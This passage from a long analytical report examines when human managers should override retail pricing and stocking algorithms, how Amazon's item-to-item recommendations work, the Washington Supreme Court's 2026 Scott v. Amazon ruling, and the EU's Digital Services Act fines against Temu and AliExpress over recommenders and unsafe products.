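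In a 12-month experiment described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) had the company honour these overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignore them in others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But they raised it by more than 23% for new products with growing sales, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall effect was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products, and keeping those lost money.

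A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, but a merchant can ask the supplier about it. While a car is under warranty, dealers supply its replacement parts and buy them from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers see demand before an independent parts shop does. The researchers learned from interviews that merchants and suppliers discuss this demand all the time. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also covered only overrides that kept a product the tool had flagged, so it can't show how well merchants choose products to remove.

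*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm, instead of overriding its result. Profits were 4.92% higher than with no human involvement. This seems a better division of work, since the merchant supplies what she knows about demand and leaves the calculation to the software. But the two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that changing a forecast is always better than overriding a result.

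The benefit was also uneven across products. In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank 17,476 products by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top fifth accounted for about 97% of the total gain, while adjustments to some less profitable products reduced profits. Merchants' adjustments helped more with new products and those from large suppliers, which fits the idea that merchants were passing on what suppliers had told them.

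### Clearance prices at Zara

The merchants had a source of information that the software lacked, but managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, seem to have overridden good advice mostly out of habit. For end-of-season clearance sales, Zara's software forecasts demand each week and recommends the prices it calculates would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

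Zara let one manager in each country, not the individual store managers, make the final decision. The managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that they often didn't. These are the figures for the autumn-winter 2010 sale:

| Countries | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
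|---|---|---|---|
| Zara owned the stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Before Zara introduced the software, managers cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and merged groups of products at different prices so that they had fewer prices to set. They seem to have kept doing both. In countries where Zara owned the stores, an override was 2.3% more likely for each extra week that stock was likely to last, and 6.8% more likely for each extra price to set within a product group. Franchise managers overrode the software slightly less when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were glad to leave the work to it.

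Unsold clothes are easier to see than revenue lost through needless discounts. A shop sometimes makes the most money by keeping prices up and leaving some stock unsold. The managers' pay rewarded them for doing this, so badly designed incentives can't explain their overrides.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the stock would have brought in at full price, but this made no clear difference. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers began following the advice about 9.5 percentage points more often. The percentage may have meant little to them until they had something to compare it with.

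Zara made each change everywhere at once, so the study could only compare franchise managers with those in Zara-owned countries, who had helped to design the changes. Compliance rose by 15 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by almost 5 among the most compliant quarter. Some of that may be chance, since people with unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average. Compliance also doesn't guarantee good pricing. The pilot suggests the software's prices were better on average, but the study didn't test whether each override lost money.

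### Blocked price cuts at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets prices by default. Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose lower ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked some of these price cuts without telling the managers. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

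The first experiment covered only price cuts that a forecast had ranked in the worse half, on about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Blocking these cuts for 15 days raised prices by 30%, reduced sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because the discounted products had been making very little profit. One likely reason the price cuts did poorly is that category managers set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different one in each.

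The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range in eight countries and blocked all price cuts in the test group. This had no clear effect on profit. But when the researchers separated the price cuts by predicted quality, they found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Category managers had knowledge of fashion trends that the software lacked, and the researchers could roughly predict when it would help.

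Two weeks is a short time in fashion, where a shop that refuses a discount today may have to offer a bigger one at the end of the season. Still, the results suggest that Zalando could allow the promising overrides and block the rest, so that category managers would have the final say only when a forecast supported their decision. If a hospital did the same with its radiologists, it could no longer say that they made the final decisions.

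### Information, inconsistency and pressure

Kesavan and colleagues give a precise condition for when changing a forecast makes it more accurate. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast, and let η be the amount the merchant adds or subtracts. After her change, the spread of the errors is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

Var(η) is the extra variation from her changes. Cov(ε, η) is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any consistent bias, she improves the forecast only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η). In the experiment, Var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance by about 1,768.

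The condition means that a merchant who knows something the algorithm doesn't can still make its forecasts worse if she also changes many of them for no good reason. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, examined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it less accurate, while large reductions usually helped.

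Some overrides are inconsistent. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modelled how each salesperson set prices at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Showing salespeople their own model's recommended price increased profits, even though the model lacked their private information about customers. Their prices had apparently varied for reasons that had little to do with the sale.

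Managers also override software under pressure. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes research by Jen Choi and colleagues at a car-parts retailer, where managers could change which parts the software assigned to each store. Some stores had independent owners, who were careful with cash and suspected the software was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the recommendations for these stores no more often than for the company's own, but 37% of the overrides reduced stock, compared with 7% at company stores. At the independent stores, managers often refused parts that would probably have sold.

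The managers overrode the software in about 48% of all decisions. The researchers judged that 38% of decisions were overrides the managers probably shouldn't have made, and that in another 10% the managers should have overridden the software but didn't. By this reckoning, about four in five overrides were mistakes. The managers made the right decision 53% of the time, whereas always following the software would have been right roughly 80% of the time. They caught about half of the software's mistakes but overrode nearly half of its good recommendations. *FM magazine* stresses that managers' judgement was more useful for new products and those with volatile demand. That agrees with Kesavan and Kushwaha's results, but it supports letting managers override the software only in those cases.

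Overrides can also make it harder to find out whether the manager or the algorithm was right. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), which summarises work by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, notes that managers' overrides change the sales data a pricing algorithm learns from. If a manager cuts a price from €40 to €30, the company learns how many people buy at €30 but not how many would have paid €40. Ignoring a few overrides at random, as Zalando and the car-parts retailer did, would supply the missing data.

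### Pay, written reasons and liability

A company can hold employees accountable for their results or for following its software. Zara paid managers by revenue and let them disagree with the tool. Penda Health in Nairobi ranked clinicians by how often they left a red warning unresolved, so overriding a warning lowered a clinician's rank even when the override was sound. Zara's approach is fairer to employees who have good reason to disagree. It also works better in shops than in clinics, because a manager who sets hundreds of prices a week soon produces enough results to be judged by, and one bad price hardly affects the total.

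The company can't learn from results alone why she disagreed, so it could ask her to write down a reason. "The supplier says dealers are reordering this part" is something the company can check six months later. "We have too much stock" adds nothing, because the software already has the stock figures. Asking for a reason every time would take too long, so the company might ask only about large or unusual overrides.

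A manager's approval is less useful if she never looks at the individual decisions. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the category managers' price cuts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, not whether each price makes sense. That is a reasonable way to control a budget, but approval doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular price.

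A customer with a claim would normally bring it against the company she bought from, whether an employee or an algorithm chose the product or set the price. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. Employees can in principle be liable for their own carelessness too, but customers have little reason to sue a stylist when the company has far more money. The employer may cut the stylist's bonus or dismiss her, but she usually faces no other consequences.

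A doctor faces more personal risk than a merchant. Her hospital may be vicariously liable if it employs her, but the patient can sue her as well, and a licensing body can restrict or end her right to practise even if her employer supports her. A merchant who is right about most new products will have a good year, but a radiologist can be sued over one misread scan even if she reads nearly all the others correctly. Her notes on why she dismissed a flag may help her hospital learn from the case, but they may also become evidence for or against her.

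Retail and medicine also differ in who is harmed by a bad override. When a merchant keeps a part in stock that nobody buys, the retailer loses money, so it has a strong reason to find out how good her overrides are. The patient suffers most of the harm when a doctor wrongly dismisses a flag, and the hospital may never hear about it.

Retailers lose that advantage when the harm falls on customers. These experiments measured sales, revenue and profit, but not whether the products hurt the people who bought them. A retail buyer whose pay depends on revenue has no financial reason to turn down a dangerous charger that sells well, and an algorithm that ranks products by expected sales will recommend it.

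## Amazon's recommendations and the Scott ruling

Most online shoppers get recommendations directly from software, with no stylist or merchant in between. Amazon's best-known recommendations appear under "Customers who bought this also bought", and the engineers who designed the method have explained how it works. In February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court allowed four families to sue Amazon, partly over products it had allegedly recommended together.

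### How item-to-item recommendation works

*Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes a method called item-to-item collaborative filtering. Earlier systems looked for customers whose purchases resembled the shopper's and suggested what those customers had bought. Amazon had 29 million customers and several million products, so searching through its customers while a shopper waited was too slow.

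Linden and his colleagues compared products instead. For each product, the software finds everyone who bought it, records what else they bought and calculates a similarity score for each pair of products. This is slow, so the software does it in advance. When a shopper arrives, it looks up the products most similar to those she has bought or rated, combines the lists and shows her the strongest matches. Two or three past purchases are enough for it to start making recommendations.

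An invented shop with six customers and four products shows the arithmetic.

| Customer | Charger | Cable | Phone case | Bin bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Chloe | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Dan | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Eva | | | | ✓ |
| Finn | | | | ✓ |

A common score is the cosine measure. If a purchase counts as 1 and no purchase as 0, it comes to:

similarity(A, B) = customers who bought both / √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

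The score is 1 if exactly the same people bought both products, and 0 if nobody did. These are the scores for the charger:

| Product | Charger buyers who bought it | All customers who bought it | Similarity to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82 |
| Bin bags | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 / √(3 × 6) = 0.71 |
| Phone case | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 1 / √(3 × 2) = 0.41 |

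A simple count would put bin bags first, because every charger buyer bought them. The cosine measure puts the cable first, with the bin bags close behind. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* describes a stricter test, which is whether people who buy one product are more likely than the average customer to buy the other. Two thirds of charger buyers bought a cable, compared with a third of all customers, so the cable passes. The bin bags fail because everybody buys them, and the phone case fails too.

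Even this test had a flaw, which Amazon took years to find. People who buy a lot are more likely to have bought any given product, so the buyers of one product seem unusually likely to buy others. In the invented shop, the three charger buyers made nine of the 13 purchases. Amazon's researchers corrected for this by giving less weight to heavy buyers' purchases, and recommendations improved greatly.

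None of these scores depends on what the products are. If the shop replaced the word "cable" with a stock number, the similarity would still be 0.82. Amazon's patent application, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000), says that collaborative filtering works "without any analysis of item content". This method is useful to a shop that sells millions of different products, because nobody has to tell the software that a charger needs a cable.

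But the software can't tell a good reason for buying two products together from a bad one. The score is the same whether people buy a pair because one completes the other, because both are on sale, or because they intend to do harm with them. If this shop sold the charger from the invented house fire, every sale would strengthen the charger's links to other products, unless the shop also took returns and complaints into account or stopped selling it. Under the tracking condition for human control, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons. A table of purchases can't do that by itself, so the people who run the shop have to respond to those reasons.

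Newer systems can go wrong in the same way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign against late-night use on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed randomly chosen users videos of celebrities telling them to get some rest. During the campaign week, their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

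Luo and colleagues think that users enjoyed the celebrities and that the recommender then gave them more celebrity videos. The recommender had data on what people watched but not on the campaign's purpose. Random assignment makes the rise convincing. The explanation is less certain, though it fits the changes in what the platform showed these users after the campaign.

### Newer rankers and paid placement

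Amazon now bases its recommendations on much more than which products are bought together. According to Amazon Science, the company's researchers have added ways to account for customers' preferred brands and styles, judge when to suggest more nappies, and tell apart people who share an account. A list kept by ACM RecSys, a research conference, includes Amazon's work on repeat purchases and on "bandits", programs that try different options and increasingly choose those that get a better response.

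Amazon also uses neural networks, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers train them to predict. For its video service, a team first trained a network to fill in the gaps in customers' viewing histories. Its suggestions were worse than a list of the most popular rentals from the previous two weeks. The team then trained it to predict what each customer would watch in the next two weeks, and it did about twice as well as item-to-item filtering. This measures how well the network predicts behaviour, but not whether the customer was glad afterwards.

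Money also affects the order of Amazon's search results. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record the search results that a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked above products with similar observable characteristics, but they gained only 30% to 60% as much prominence as sponsored products did. Android Authority's *Tired of low-quality, no-name brands on Amazon?* (July 2026) described a free tool that hides advertisements and obscure brands from Amazon's pages, which suggests that some shoppers are tired of seeing them.

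A shopper who sees a charger at the top of the page can't tell from its position whether Amazon expects her to like it or somebody paid to put it there. Amazon also decides on every addition to the ranking. Amazon's original table could plausibly be described as a record of what customers had done, but it is much harder to describe a ranking that includes paid places that way.

### How far suggestions change choices

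If shoppers would have bought the same things anyway, a recommender has little causal responsibility for what they buy. Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't show how many purchases the recommender caused, because someone looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat that she would otherwise have searched for.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts call this a convenience click in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015). They wanted to separate such clicks from those the recommendation caused. They had nine months of Amazon browsing records, from 2013 and 2014, for 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar. About 30% of visits to product pages came from recommendations.

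The researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose at least fivefold, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. Such a rush puts the recommendations in front of many more people, although interest in the recommended products hasn't risen. Any extra clicks must then be due to the recommendations:

causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks / extra visits

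Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits produce 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause about 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the shoppers behind the other 9 would have found the product anyway.

Across more than 4,000 products, the causal click rate was about 3%, and at least three quarters of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. If that share held for every kind of recommendation on the site, recommendations would cause roughly 8% of visits to product pages. This estimate agrees well with an earlier experiment that randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not. Those who saw them viewed 5% to 9% more pages.

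The study covers only the "also bought" lists and over-represents ebooks, and the researchers could see visits but not purchases. Its estimate may be too low if people who rush to a page for one product browse less than usual. Sharma and colleagues, however, consider it an upper limit, partly because shoppers would search harder on a site without recommendations. The records are more than ten years old, and Amazon's rankers have changed a great deal since.

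An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, seems at first to show a far larger effect. In a study of 555,800 people, Tianshu Sun and colleagues removed personal data from the home-page recommendations of randomly chosen customers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports that the recommendations became concentrated on fewer products, and that clicks and sales fell sharply. According to a summary from Sun's business school, USC Marshall (2023), customers were 75% less likely to click on a recommended product and the value of purchases fell by 81%.

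The 81% probably covers only purchases made through the home-page recommendations, although the summary reads as if customers had almost stopped buying from Alibaba. A companion paper on the same customers, *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that they bought more through search. It uses the change to study where people's wishes come from. Without personal data, the home page showed four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture, and customers searched for 20% more products of those kinds, often in general terms. It showed 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and customers searched for 9% more products in those categories, using longer and more specific phrases.

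Seeing furniture seems to have given people the idea of buying some, while people who already wanted a particular coat went looking for it. The Alibaba results are therefore compatible with those from Amazon. Many shoppers can find what they want without help, but a recommender can also create a new desire. One of the researchers worked for Alibaba.

Recent studies also suggest moderate effects. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people would watch Netflix 4% less if it used an older personalised method, and 12% less if it recommended whatever was popular. These figures come from a statistical model, which the researchers checked against a randomised experiment. Five of the six researchers work for Netflix.

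In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers on Amazon's site. The shoppers chose similar products and didn't search longer or go to other shops. In a later version of the paper, the economists calculate that removing the brands would still make consumers 5.5% worse off, because some people prefer them. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after they had completed the research.

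This result matters for safety as well as competition. If a shop withdraws a charger that may be unsafe but sells others like it, the withdrawal will probably inconvenience customers very little, so it would be harder to justify keeping the charger on sale for their benefit. The experiment hid ordinary goods with close substitutes, though, so it can't show what happens when a product has none.

None of these studies measured harm. They also report averages across many thousands of people, but a court has to decide what a company's conduct did to particular customers.

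### The families' allegations

In *Scott v. Amazon*, the families of four people who died by suicide allege that Amazon sold their relatives a toxic chemical, although people had been warning the company since 2018 that some buyers were using it to end their lives. The families also say that Amazon's recommendations paired the chemical with related items and that the company deleted customer reviews warning of the danger.

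Nobody has proved any of this. Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the two lawsuits before either side presented evidence. At that stage, judges must assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, and can dismiss a case only if no facts consistent with that account would entitle the plaintiffs to compensation. The Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) therefore settles whether the families may try to prove their claims, but not whether Amazon did anything wrong.

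The families rely on a state statute that makes a seller liable for harm its negligence causes. According to their law firm, C.A. Goldberg, two trial courts let the claims go ahead. The state's Court of Appeals then ruled for Amazon in 2024.

### Whether the buyer's act ended Amazon's responsibility

The Court of Appeals accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care. But it held that the buyers' own acts were a superseding cause, meaning that they broke the legal link between Amazon's conduct and the deaths. It relied on a 1930 decision about a taxi company. The court read that decision to mean that a defendant, whatever it knew, isn't liable for a suicide unless it had a special relationship with the person or its negligence had left the person unable to act voluntarily.

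The Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling on 19 February 2026. Justice Whitener's majority opinion relies heavily on what Amazon allegedly knew. She cites a 1971 case in which a hospital argued that a patient's suicide attempt had ended its responsibility. The court in that case disagreed because the hospital knew of the risk and had a duty to protect the patient from it. If a duty exists because of a known danger, it would make little sense to excuse a breach of that duty because the danger came about.

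The families say that Amazon, like the hospital, knew of the risk beforehand. Assuming this was true, the court couldn't rule out that Amazon's sales practices had caused the deaths. It held that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that blocks the families' claims.

Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harm from what it sells, but only harm that is foreseeable. The ruling leaves a jury to decide whether these deaths were foreseeable, and so whether the duty covered them.

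Three justices wrote separately, and they disagree about how far to go.

| Opinion | Does the buyer's act end the seller's responsibility? |
|---|---|
| Court of Appeals (2024) | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| Majority, Supreme Court | Not as a matter of law; a jury decides whether the harm was foreseeable |
| Justice González | A jury should decide |
| Justice Mungia | No, because the act isn't voluntary in the legal sense |
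| Justice Gordon McCloud | Not necessarily; a jury should decide in each case |

Mungia argues that the law doesn't treat a decision made under duress as voluntary, and that people who end their lives act under overwhelming pain. He also points out that the old rule dates from a time when a victim who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Since the 1970s, Washington has instead reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault. A jury can therefore hold both a seller and a buyer partly responsible, and judges no longer need a rule that assigns all the responsibility to one of them.

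Gordon McCloud agrees with most of this but doesn't want to replace one blanket rule with another. Her position seems the most careful, since people's circumstances differ so much, though it leaves sellers less sure what to expect.

The reasoning should also help the man whose recommended charger burned down his kitchen. If even a deliberate act of self-harm doesn't automatically end a seller's responsibility, accepting a recommendation probably doesn't either. He would still have to show that the shop was careless, for example that it kept selling the charger after receiving complaints about overheating.

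### Amazon's arguments about misuse

Amazon argued that it had no duty to protect buyers from a danger that was obvious or known to them. It also argued that courts have long refused to hold sellers liable when people misuse a product that isn't defective, even if the misuse is foreseeable. The justices replied that Amazon can still raise misuse as a defence later in the case, but that misuse doesn't remove the duty of care.

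Amazon's more difficult objection is that there is no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling a product. It said a retailer might be liable for continuing to sell a product after hearing of one incident, and juries would in effect decide which well-made products people may buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, had also urged the court to reject liability when users intentionally misuse a product against the manufacturer's warning. Writing from the defence side, the law firm Reed Smith calls the ruling "palpably wrong" and stresses that the chemical has legitimate uses.

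The majority said only that Amazon was exaggerating what it means to let a case continue. The majority was right, but it didn't say how many warnings are too many for a retailer. People can misuse almost anything, and a company as large as Amazon must hear about a lot of misuse.

Mungia's opinion offers a partial answer. He would impose duties on sellers of a product that has no household use and is quickly fatal, when the seller knows that vulnerable people are misusing it. Very few products fit that description, so his rule wouldn't expose a shop to claims over most of its stock. It still doesn't give a number, but negligence law rarely does. Courts usually weigh how serious and how likely the harm is, and how easily the defendant could have prevented it.

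According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, Amazon also said it didn't know these customers were likely to harm themselves. EPIC replied that Amazon can often tell how its users are likely to use a product because it collects so much data about them. Mungia similarly thinks a seller can have reason to know that a customer is vulnerable without meeting her in person.

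EPIC is right that Amazon sees patterns that no single buyer or family can see. But Amazon can't tell from a pattern across many customers which of them are in danger, and trying to find out would mean examining their private lives more closely. It could instead restrict who can buy the product or exclude it from recommendations, neither of which requires profiling anyone.

### Whether an algorithm is neutral

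González agreed with much of the majority opinion but wrote separately about the recommendations. "Algorithms are not neutral," he wrote, because Amazon created them to sell more products. He sees no difference between recommending these items together online and putting them side by side on a shelf. If the families prove their allegations, he thinks a jury could find that Amazon acted recklessly or even intentionally, both of which are more serious than negligence.

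Like a shop shelf, a web page makes some purchases easier than others, and the shop decides what the display is for. But an employee who arranges a shelf sees which products she is putting together, while item-to-item software can pair two products without anyone at the company noticing, so it would be hard to call the first such pairing intentional.

Once someone at Amazon knows from a warning what a pairing may lead to, leaving it in place is a human decision, and the company can no longer say that the software merely reflects what customers buy. The families' case would therefore be much stronger if they could show that the warnings reached people who could have changed the recommendations. In a company of Amazon's size, a complaint to customer service may never reach the team that runs the recommender. A jury might see that as an explanation for Amazon's inaction or as a further failure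 of care.

The families are also in a better position than the widow in the Alabama heart-screening case. She lost her negligence claim against the developer partly because she hadn't identified a mistake in any task the developer was responsible for. The families accuse Amazon of specific acts that it controlled.

### The federal ruling in March 2026

Three weeks later, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, applied the decision in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) and revived a similar lawsuit by two other families. The judges concluded that, under Washington's statute, a seller can be liable for negligence even if the product isn't defective, whereas the EU's Product Liability Directive requires a defect. They left it to a jury to decide whether better warnings would have prevented the deaths, and expressed no view on whether the families would win. The ruling is unpublished,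 so it generally doesn't bind later courts.

The claim about deleted reviews didn't survive. The lower court held that it was blocked by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over content their users post, and the families didn't challenge this on appeal. González suggested that removing such information could make Amazon liable under the state statute, so federal law may limit that part of his argument. The Ninth Circuit didn't consider whether Section 230 also protects product recommendations.

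Related cases that courts had put on hold can now also continue, EPIC says, but no jury appears to have heard any of them yet. To prove the claim about recommendations, the families will need Amazon's records of what it showed these buyers and when. Amazon could reply that the buyers would have found the related items anyway. Shoppers probably would have done so for most of the clicks that Sharma and colleagues studied. But the claim that Amazon should have stopped selling the chemical doesn't depend on any recommendation, so that reply wouldn't answer it.

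## EU fines against Temu and AliExpress

The families suing Amazon will have to prove what the company knew and how its conduct contributed to the deaths. In the European Union, a regulator can act against a marketplace before any customer has proved an injury, because the largest platforms have a legal duty to study and reduce the risks their design creates. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined two Chinese-owned marketplaces, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), for neglecting this duty. In both decisions, which concern illegal and unsafe products, the Commission criticised how the company dealt with the risk that its recommendations would spread such products.

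### The duties in the Digital Services Act

The EU imposed the fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. AliExpress has around 193 million users in Europe and Temu has 130 million, according to ChannelNews' *AliExpress Hit With Record A$895M EU Fine Over Illegal Products*. Four articles of the DSA matter most for recommendations.

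| Article | Applies to | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | State in its terms, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender systems and any options for changing them |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one option for each recommender that isn't based on profiling |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them |
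| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks |

Under Article 27, a shop has to name the criteria that matter most in its ranking and explain their relative importance. It might say it ranks chargers by past sales, price and the shopper's browsing history, with sales counting most. It doesn't have to publish the formula or explain each suggestion. Profiling in Article 38 means automatically using someone's personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their tastes.

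The spread of illegal content is one of the systemic risks in Article 34, and a listing for an illegal product counts as illegal content. A platform must consider how its recommenders, advertising and content moderation affect that risk. Moderation here means finding and removing illegal listings and penalising the sellers. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommenders as one possible remedy, but the platform largely chooses which measures to take.

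The DSA sets no maximum share of illegal products, and it doesn't oblige a platform to monitor everything its sellers post. A marketplace can therefore comply with the law while some dangerous chargers remain on sale. It can also break the law by assessing the danger badly, even if no charger has hurt anyone.

### Test purchases and Temu's risk assessment

The European Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance data also showed that many products in these categories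 broke the rules.

The announcement doesn't give the percentages or explain how the testers chose the products. If they picked chargers that already looked suspicious, the failure rate isn't a good estimate for the average charger on Temu. Customs officers may also concentrate on suspicious parcels. But the Commission didn't need an exact rate to show that Temu had seriously underestimated the problem. Temu could have bought and tested chargers itself, whereas the man in the hypothetical house fire couldn't have tested his before buying it.

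The Commission found three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and it had greatly underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It had also not properly assessed how the design of its service could spread these products, including through its recommendation systems and promotion by paid influencers.

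In its finding about recommenders, the Commission faulted Temu for not properly investigating how many dangerous chargers its software had recommended. The Commission didn't report a number itself.

Temu told Euronews (2026) that it respects the DSA's objectives but contests the decision and considers the fine "disproportionate". *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* (Tar and Crofts, 2026) reported in August that two companies behind Temu, PDD Holdings and Whaleco Technology, had appealed. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Temu still had to submit a plan for correcting its risk assessment.

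### Temu's action plan

The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists five measures:

- a risk analysis specific to Temu
- reliable metrics to show whether its safeguards reduce the risk
- an assessment of the limits of its moderation
- an examination of whether its recommenders increase the spread of illegal goods
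- an examination of deliberate manipulation, such as sellers using Temu's features to promote listings that may be illegal

Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to produce an interim risk assessment. It must cover the six months to 30 November 2026.

One way to examine the recommenders would be to compare what they show with what is on sale:

amplification = share of recommended products that are illegal / share of all listed products that are illegal

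Suppose that 2% of all listings are illegal but 5% of the products in the recommendation slots are. The amplification is 2.5, meaning a recommended product is 2.5 times as likely to be illegal as a randomly chosen listing. Temu can't count illegal products it hasn't detected, so it would have to estimate both percentages by buying and testing random samples of all listings and of recommended products. Even with an amplification of 1, the recommender would still do harm by bringing extra viewers to dangerous products.

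Temu has promised to examine its recommenders, which may not lead it to change them. EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) points out that the Commission's acceptance of Temu's plan doesn't show that customers now see fewer illegal products. A company spokesperson said Temu now assesses risk differently than it did in 2024, when it was first required to do so.

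The European Commission is also pursuing Temu over the separate duty to reduce risks. On 17 November it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Temu's product checks and sanctions seemed ineffective and its moderation weak. Temu can respond to these preliminary findings before the Commission decides.

### AliExpress's recommendations and its moderation

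The EU fined Alibaba's AliExpress on 20 July 2026 for failures in both assessing and reducing risk. The fine is the largest so far under the DSA but below the maximum of 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026).

CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a Spanish version of the announcement, details the Commission's findings. The Commission found that AliExpress hadn't adequately assessed how its recommendation and advertising systems worsened the spread of illegal products. In the Commission's tests, the site recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. This goes further than the Temu finding because the Commission observed the promotion, but it doesn't show how many people bought a dangerous product because of a recommendation.

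Most of the other findings concern moderation. AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected illegal products, and hadn't realistically compared the number of human moderators with their workload. According to Engadget's *AliExpress hit with record $629 million fine*, employees sometimes had only "tens of seconds" to decide whether a product met EU standards. Radiologists in the German screening study spent about as long on mammograms tagged "normal", but they had the relevant image in front of them, whereas a moderator, like a shopper, can't see a charger's wiring from its listing.

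The announcements keep the two subjects apart, although news reports often run them together.

| Decision | Findings about recommenders | Findings about moderation and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Temu, May 2026: assessing risk | Did not properly assess how recommenders and influencer promotion could spread illegal products | None announced |
| AliExpress, July 2026: assessing risk | Did not adequately assess how recommendations and advertising spread illegal products | Overestimated its detection system and did not properly assess whether it had enough moderators |
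| AliExpress, July 2026: reducing risk | None announced | Left detected products online for weeks, let penalised shops keep trading, and failed to stop counterfeits or products listed in the wrong category |
| Temu, November 2026 (preliminary): reducing risk | None announced | Ineffective product checks and sanctions, and weak moderation |

In both cases, the findings about recommenders fall under the duty to assess risk. The Commission has not announced a fine against either company for failing to change a recommender. Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, a report for the German site ComputerBase, attributes €110 million of the AliExpress fine to poor risk assessment and €440 million to inadequate measures. If that is right, the finding about recommenders falls within the €110 million. However, the Commission's announcement doesn't give this split, and some of the report's deadlines conflict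 with the official ones.

Recommenders and moderation affect a shopper's exposure differently:

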